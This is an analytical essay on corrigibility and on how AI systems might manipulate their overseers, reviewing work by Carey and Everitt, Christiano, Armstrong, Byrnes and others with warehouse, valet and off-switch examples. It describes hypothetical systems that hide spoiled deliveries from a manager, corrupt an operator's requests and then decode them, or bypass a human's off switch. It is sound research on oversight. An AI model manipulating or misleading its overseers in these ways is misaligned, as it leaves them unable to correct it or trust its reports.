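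Carroll and colleagues show that the difficulty goes beyond facts. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. Once he believes them, he wants more. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and doesn't want to be nudged. Once she feels energetic, she approves of the nudging. Most people would object to influencing Bob this way and might well approve of influencing Diana, but the two cases are mathematically identical. A rule based only on this structure must treat them the same way.

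They also compare eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either fails to prevent some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings.

### Giving the model to an observer

If the system that writes the reports shouldn't contain a model of the manager, a separate human or artificial observer could hold that model and measure how the reports affect her.

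The observer might begin by examining the reports. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and watch for more politicised answers. This is a good way to catch a company that changes its chatbot's instructions, but it would miss a system that has always left spoiled deliveries out of its reports, because those reports haven't changed.

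Asking the system about its aims wouldn't reveal such influence either. In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking an AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, and then asking related questions. He reasoned that an AI secretly trying to change his beliefs would have to tell increasingly elaborate lies.

Another commenter replied with the example of an honest AI that offers to explain the arguments for and against a moral view. Its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and its effort to make the arguments clear also makes them very convincing. The user could question it at length, get honest answers and still end up convinced of something wrong. Christiano thought this deserved separate work but ranked it well below the problem of an AI with bad motives.

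So the observer has to examine the reader. In the warehouse, the observer could choose at random between the usual short report and a full one each evening, ask the manager a few questions after she reads it, and check her answers against the delivery log. If she is wrong about spoilage more often after short reports, the observer has found an influence that the system could not detect. Large effects would show up quickly. If the operator in the earlier example reviewed twenty deliberately faulty plans with each kind of report, the operator would catch about eighteen after plain reports and six after glossy ones.

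Small effects are much harder to measure. Even with 2,566 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the covert effect in the chatbot experiment ran from roughly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. An observer with only one manager to study has to measure her repeatedly, and the measurements interfere with one another because she remembers Monday's report on Tuesday, and daily questions about spoilage will make her look for it.

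This arrangement moves the representation of the manager from the system to the observer. Somebody still has to collect information about the manager and keep it accurate. But like the police department's formula, the observer only makes predictions and doesn't choose what the reports say, so a mistake in its model doesn't directly make a report more misleading.

The separation works only to the extent that the observer's findings don't reach the system. If the findings count towards the system's score, the system has an incentive to influence the manager's answers, and each result gives it information about her. If the findings go only to engineers, who occasionally change the rules for reports, much less of that information reaches the system, but the manager may be misinformed for months before anyone corrects the reports.

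The observer also needs a standard to compare the overseer with. Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden techniques isn't enough, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could lead people to the same beliefs or values by gentler means. One has to compare what a person now believes or values with some idealised version of the outcome. For spoiled deliveries, the log provides that standard.

His own example has no such record. A billionaire with only vague ideas about charity asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, human health or animal welfare, any of which would fit the billionaire's existing views. An observer could measure how far the lessons moved the billionaire towards animal charities, but could not tell from this whether he should have ended up favouring them.

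## What a system would need to know to avoid manipulation

An observer who measures how much the valet's lessons changed the billionaire still needs a standard for how the billionaire should have turned out. *The limits of corrigibility* begins with a case that looks easier. The billionaire is writing his will and wants to divide his money among his grandnephews, so he asks the valet to bring him the family photograph albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change how he remembers a grandnephew, and therefore how much that grandnephew inherits, by putting certain pictures on top.

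Armstrong suggests that the valet should choose a representative selection or, better, ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose relevant pictures. But what counts as representative depends on the purpose. Suppose one nephew visits only at Christmas, when everybody takes photographs, and another comes every Sunday, when nobody does. A random draw from the albums favours the Christmas visitor, while a selection weighted by time spent together favours the Sunday visitor. Both selections consist of genuine photographs, so the valet could present either without lying.

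Armstrong thinks an AI could probably learn from examples to avoid tricks, threats and slanted information, but an AI able to convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation would not need those methods.

In a harder version of the case, the billionaire says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If coaxing fails, should the valet choose photographs with flattery in mind anyway? Perhaps only a manipulative conversation would get the billionaire to admit the truth. Or perhaps he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. The valet could then serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was, and might choose different photographs for each.

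In cases like these, judging the valet by his results seems to require knowing the billionaire's true values. Armstrong grants that an AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, or might know that someone should value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing what the safe contains. But he thinks the AI would still have done most of the work needed to establish what the person values, and might as well pursue those values directly.

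### An algorithm that needs the answer first

The same difficulty appears in Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, which maximises the task reward among policies that are obedient and cautious and keep the overseer vigilant. If any such policy exists, the algorithm finds one. The task reward can be the value of the orders filled, but the definitions of vigilance and caution both use U, the overseer's true utility.

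Carey and Everitt call this unsatisfactory. Anyone who had U could build a system to maximise it, which would make instructions much less useful. Designers also wanted corrigibility to protect against mistakes in a system's utility function, but this algorithm depends on that function being correct. Suppose letting the warehouse system continue benefits the manager by 4 but carries an even chance of a spoiled delivery. If a spoiled delivery costs her 10, continuing is worth −1 and she should stop the system. If the designers put the cost at 1, the algorithm calculates that continuing is worth 3.5. It will then accept reports that lead her to leave the system running, because she still counts as vigilant under the designers' figure.

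The vigilance constraint requires less information about U than maximising U does. It depends only on whether continuing is better or worse than stopping, and it allows the overseer to stop the system too often. An estimate that never overrates continuing relative to stopping would therefore be enough, though it would cause unnecessary shutdowns. For example, if the designers put the cost of spoilage at 15, any report that keeps the manager vigilant by their estimate also keeps her vigilant by her own. But even with rough values, the algorithm needs to predict what she would learn under every policy and whether she would press the button.

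Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer or training a system to explain the consequences of its plans. They expect some existing methods to fall short because the constraint requires vigilance with probability one.

A designer could aim for a system that never manipulates its overseer and hope that the overseer stays vigilant as a result. In a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), Carey objected that someone would first need to argue in more detail that avoiding intentional manipulation leaves people able to give adequate instructions. The short warehouse report is a counterexample, because it keeps the manager from pressing the button even though nobody intended it to mislead her.

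### Asking whether she would object

Paul Christiano thinks a system needs to know much less. In a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, he considers systems that act on what the overseer wants in the short term, including how she wants them to treat her. Such a system stops when she presses the button because she wants it to, so it needs no compensating reward. He argues that a system doesn't need a particularly accurate model of the overseer's preferences to predict that she wants her off button to work or that she doesn't want to be lied to.

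In one version, the system evaluates an action by predicting how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" If the system is considering the action because it would deceive her, Christiano thinks her objection should be easy to predict. He thinks it is much easier to tell whether somebody is being misled than to work out how to mislead them strategically. This is a strong point against the demanding view, because a system able to plan an elaborate deception must already predict what its victim will believe. The ability to recognise deception should therefore improve as systems become more capable. Christiano sets aside whether the predictions stay reliable in situations unlike those in training.

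The short report is a harder case, since the system chooses it for being short. The manager will probably approve if she is asked only about sending a short report, but she will object if the question adds that she will finish it believing no deliveries have spoiled, when three have. A predictor of her answers can therefore catch the problem only if the description includes the effect on her beliefs, which requires a model of those beliefs. The system also needs some idea of what she cares about, because every report leaves her ignorant of something, and she minds not knowing about spoiled food much more than not knowing the colour of the shelf labels. Christiano expects a rough idea to be enough.

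Christiano also thinks that a system can start with rough knowledge of its overseer and improve it. A system that represents the overseer's preferences imperfectly can still predict that she would want the errors fixed, so it helps her fix them and tries to build successors that represent her better. He compares this to a broad basin, where a ball that starts anywhere inside rolls towards the bottom. A system that has almost the same values as its overseer, and defers to her only because this serves those values, is less safe because a slight difference could make the two adversaries.

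In the discussion under *The limits of corrigibility*, he proposes asking an AI what it is trying to achieve. This proposal relies on the same kind of correction. If the AI answered that it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it that it had misunderstood how he wanted to be treated, and it would change its behaviour.

Rohin Shah also thought that corrigibility need not be about outcomes. He saw it as wanting to help people and knowing certain things, such as that one may be wrong about what they value and that helping them includes letting them understand one's real reasoning. On this view, the valet could acceptably steer the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not because such charities are easier for him to assess. Ideally, he would describe all the arguments he thought might persuade the billionaire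 and ask how the billionaire would want to be persuaded. Shah admitted that good motives would be hard to test for in a case like this.

### Two replies

Armstrong answered that truthful replies can easily mislead. If asked what he was trying to achieve, the valet could truthfully say that he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will, even if he had put the unflattering photographs of one nephew on top. Armstrong was still more hopeful about making an AI's answers informative than about the rest of the problem. He also thought that Christiano's proposal did little for cases like the charity lessons, in which the AI has to work out the person's preferences.

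Wei Dai worried that small, honest mistakes about how a user wants to be changed could build up. That depends on whether the AI serves the user as they were at the start or as they are now. Suppose the AI moves the user's values by a small amount e in the wrong direction every month. If it also compares the current values with the original ones and undoes half of the existing gap each month, the gap never exceeds 2e. If it uses the current values as its standard, it has no gap to undo, and after five years the user's values are 60e from where they began.

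Wei Dai pointed out that the basin exists only if the AI serves the current user, and that the AI can then move the basin. Christiano accepted both points but still thought the AI should serve the current user. An AI that held users to their original values would avoid the problem, but it would also undo changes the users had made for good reasons.

Wei Dai added that a user may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop. The AI's default behavior would then largely determine how those values change, and the user might end up with values quite different from those they would have reached by thinking alone. Christiano considered this less urgent. He pointed out that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties have also changed people's values in ways they never endorsed, and he thought it plausible that AI would do less of this. He wanted an AI that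 helps people in the way they want, and he did not expect it to save them from every moral mistake. Wei Dai said he was asking only for an AI as competent at moral philosophy as it is at science and persuasion.

The disagreement is mostly about which cases matter. The manager knows that she wants to hear about spoiled deliveries, and the modest view gives the right result for her. The billionaire does not know what makes a charity good, so the valet learns very little about what to teach him by predicting what he would object to.

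### Defining manipulation by comparison

A definition of manipulation might let designers write down a prohibition on it without describing any particular person's values. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews a stopgap from Max Harms that penalises any departure from the values a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. Designers don't have to say which values are better, but applying the penalty requires forecasting the person's values both with and without the AI's action.

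Besides discouraging useful conversations, this comparison can favor the wrong outcome. Suppose a salesman will persuade the manager to care only about price unless the system argues back. The baseline is the values she would have if the system did nothing, which here are the changed ones, so the system gets a penalty for helping her resist him. The comparison also covers only her values, so the system gets no penalty for the short report, which changes what she believes about the deliveries but not what she wants.

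Steven Byrnes considers a different baseline, the conclusion the person would reach after unlimited reflection in good circumstances. By this standard, an AI counsels her if it pushes her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it pushes her away from it. This handles the salesman example, but it again requires the AI to know something close to her true values. Byrnes is also unsure that such reflection would have a well-defined result, and he has no idea how to train an AI with such an abstract aim.

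### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed a way to test a system without defining manipulation, by checking whether the overseer would still get what she wanted if she wanted something else. Turner called this property non-obstruction and suggested that it is the underlying reason people want corrigible systems. Carey and Everitt made it precise by considering pairs of changes, one to the overseer's utility function and one to how she gives instructions. A system is non-obstructive if, after each pair of changes, she does at least as well with it running as she would if it shut down.

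Suppose the manager wants full shelves. If she instead wanted to empty the warehouse and sell the building, she would press the button in different circumstances. A system that kept ordering stock whatever she pressed might serve her well given what she actually wants, but it would obstruct her if she wanted to sell.

Carey and Everitt proved that a policy is obedient and keeps the overseer vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive for every pair of changes that preserves vigilance. A pair preserves vigilance if the overseer remains vigilant after the changes in every circumstance where she was vigilant before.

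One direction of the proof repeats the earlier argument that a vigilant overseer with an obedient system does at least as well as if the system had shut down. For the other direction, suppose she fails to press the button in some circumstance where she should. We can then define a utility function that matches hers except that it is lower by α when she fails to stop the system in that circumstance. If α is large enough, she is worse off than if the system had shut down, however rare the circumstance is. The same construction works for an instruction that the system ignores.

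The condition on the changes is substantial. If the manager's new plans also made her stop reading the reports, the theorem would not cover them. The equivalence also leaves out caution, so a system that had made itself indispensable could pass.

Non-obstruction is a test of behaviour, so the system need not contain a model of the overseer. An ordering system that sends no reports might pass if its manager walks round the warehouse every day and can see when to stop it. But whoever applies the test has to know how she would act if she wanted any of a wide range of things. And because the test compares running the system only with shutting it down, a system that manipulates her can still pass if it brings enough benefits.

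### Whether an exact definition exists

Byrnes doubts that manipulation has an exact definition, or at least one that would help align an AI. He thinks the everyday notion depends on a picture of free will in which a person's choices start with the person and have no earlier cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and the victim presses it, people trace the press to Bob's will and say he manipulated the victim. But every wish has earlier causes, including hormones, upbringing and past conversations. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

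If Byrnes is right, a better model of the overseer may weaken the restraint on manipulation that it was meant to support. A system that can predict how the manager will respond to each of fifty reports may represent her decision as a result of its choice of report. Its predictions would then not use the idea that she decides freely after some reports and not after others. Byrnes observes that people who become good at influencing others mostly keep doing it and call it inspiration or leadership. He fears that an AI that wanted both to avoid manipulation and to achieve something in the world would do the same.

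However, some definitions of manipulation do not depend on free will. Philosophers have defined it as influence that moves beliefs away from the truth, or as influence by someone who does not care whether their method reveals reasons. A system could predict with certainty that a candid report will lead the manager to press the button and a flattering one will not. Both reactions have causes, but only the candid report leaves her with a true belief and a good reason to act on it. Byrnes's argument is more convincing about what people ultimately want, because there is no record like the delivery log to check their wishes against.

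He also considers giving up on defining manipulation and having an AI learn which interactions people regard as good or bad. The AI would then avoid manipulation because people dislike being manipulated. He worries that the AI could gradually shift people's judgements and so change the standard it was following.

### A reply from the structure of problem-solving

John Wentworth, who read a draft of Byrnes's post, replied that the notion may be more general than human intuitions about the will. He assumes that a general intelligence splits problems into subproblems and hands each to another instance of the same problem-solver. One instance might achieve its own subgoal more efficiently by taking over another, so that both worked on the same thing. If this happened all the time, the system could never solve anything complicated. He concludes that the parts must refrain from hacking or manipulating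 one another, and that any powerful general intelligence must have found a way to ensure this. Wentworth admits that his argument does not identify the method, but he guesses that different intelligences would arrive at the same one.

Byrnes thinks that human minds do not have such separate parts. Someone trying to dry a wet sweater before going out does not ruin it on high heat, because the wish to look nice stays in the back of their mind throughout. He thinks this suggests only the obvious plan for AI, which is to keep the supervisor's wishes in mind in the same way. Wentworth replied that people often get caught up in a subgoal and forget what it was for.

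Another commenter thought that the puzzle remains even if a mind works on one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but will not seriously consider making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more. The puzzle is why the person considers only the first plan, when both would influence their later self.

Wentworth's argument gives some reason to expect a system to have a general notion of leaving another process's goals alone, but less reason to expect it to apply this notion to its overseer. A system's parts have to cooperate for it to perform well. The warehouse system would fill fewer orders if its delivery planner took over its stock counter, but it may fill more if it misleads the manager. Designers would still have to get the system to treat the manager as it treats its own parts.

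### A good model of the overseer is not enough

A system could represent its overseer well, and even aim to serve her, and still distort what she tells it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the usual starting point for such systems, a game in which a robot aims to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

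Suppose the robot thinks that a bulk order is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Ordering at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows which kind of order it is, she allows the good one and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6. In general, the advantage of waiting is

E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

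where U is the value of the action to the human and π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

The result depends on her judgement being good. If she makes the right choice with probability r, waiting is worth 10r − 4, which is better than ordering at once only if r is above 0.6. A robot that learned she is right only half the time on Fridays would have a reason to bypass her then. The result also depends on the robot being uncertain, because if it is certain that the order is good for her, any chance of her wrongly stopping it is a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think not waiting for a human's approval is sometimes appropriate, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool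 should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The rational human in this game already knows what the action is worth to her, so the robot gains nothing by changing her mind. Carey and Everitt also let the system distort what the human asks for. In their chatbot example, the system can manipulate the user into requesting the opposite of what they want and then do the opposite of what they request. It therefore shuts down whenever the user really wants it to, but it does so by disobeying requests it has corrupted. If the user simply wanted the system to do as it was told, this policy would give them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

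Their Example 26 shows why a system designed to help might do something similar. An operator wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability, and 0 means shutdown. If the system leaves her alone, she reports her wish correctly. If it manipulates her, she reports a different number. The system is supposed to maximise her utility, which it has to learn from what she does, and her utility includes a bonus when it manipulates her. The manipulation could be, for example, a rushed questionnaire that saves her time but garbles her answers predictably. A system that knows how the answers are garbled can work out what she wanted, deliver it and also get her the bonus.

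The two versions of the operator differ only in whether manipulation shifts her report by one place or by two. (The text says that the second operator always reports accurately, but the diagram and the decoding rule both use a shift of two.) The diagram in Carey's thesis gives her utility as

s(2·[d₂ = l] + d₁ − 1),

where s is 1 if the system keeps running, the bracket is 1 if it does what she wants, and d₁ is 1 if it manipulates her. Asking plainly is then worth 2/3 on average, and manipulating and decoding correctly is worth 4/3. Using the wrong decoding is worth 0, although Carey and Everitt report −2/3. Reducing the bonus for manipulation from 1 to 0.1 brings the results close to the ones they describe:

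| What the system does | Manipulation shifts her report by one | Manipulation shifts her report by two |
|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly and does what she says | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulates her and corrects for a shift of one | 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Manipulates her and corrects for a shift of two | −0.60 | 0.73 |

With these numbers, the system manipulates the operator only if it is more than 95 per cent sure which way the manipulation will shift her report. A well-calibrated system would seldom be wrong. But if it is confident and wrong, she ends up worse off than if it had shut down, and she can't correct the mistake by instructing the system because it reinterprets her instructions. Asking her plainly works for both versions of the operator, and the system doesn't need a theory of how she responds to manipulation to do it.

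This system represents the operator's wishes and how she reports them, and its utility function favors her doing well but doesn't count being manipulated as a harm to her. If it did, and she disliked manipulation enough to outweigh the time it saves, the bonus would become negative and the system would ask her plainly. This supports Christiano's view that knowing one simple fact about what people want can matter more than an accurate model of the rest. It also shows why that fact needs to be in the system's aims as well as in its model.

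### The least that each approach requires

The approaches differ widely in how much the system must represent. The requirements below are minimums, and some would not be enough to protect the overseer in every case.

| Approach | Least that the system must represent |
|---|---|
| Judging influence by its outcome | The person's values, at least well enough to mark out a range of acceptable outcomes, and how its actions would affect what the person believes and wants |
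| Constrained algorithm | What the overseer would know and whether she would press the button under each policy, and whether continuing is better for her than stopping |
| Predicting whether she would object | Her answer to a description of the action, where the description includes any false belief it would give her |
| Good motives | That she has wishes of her own, that it may be wrong about them, and whether she understands its reasoning |
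| Comparison with doing nothing | Her values with and without its action, but no ranking of them |
| Non-obstruction | Nothing about her, if its behaviour already leaves her able to judge and it always obeys; otherwise much the same as the constrained algorithm |
| Learned judgements of good and bad influence | Which interactions people approve of |
| A general rule against overwriting goals | That the overseer has goals, and which of its actions would overwrite them |

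The warehouse system can add the missing line about the spoiled deliveries only if it predicts what the manager will believe after reading the report, compares that with the delivery log, and knows that she cares about spoilage. This takes a small model of her beliefs and one fact about her preferences. The valet has no log to consult, so he could know exactly how each photograph would affect the billionaire and still not know which ones to put on top.
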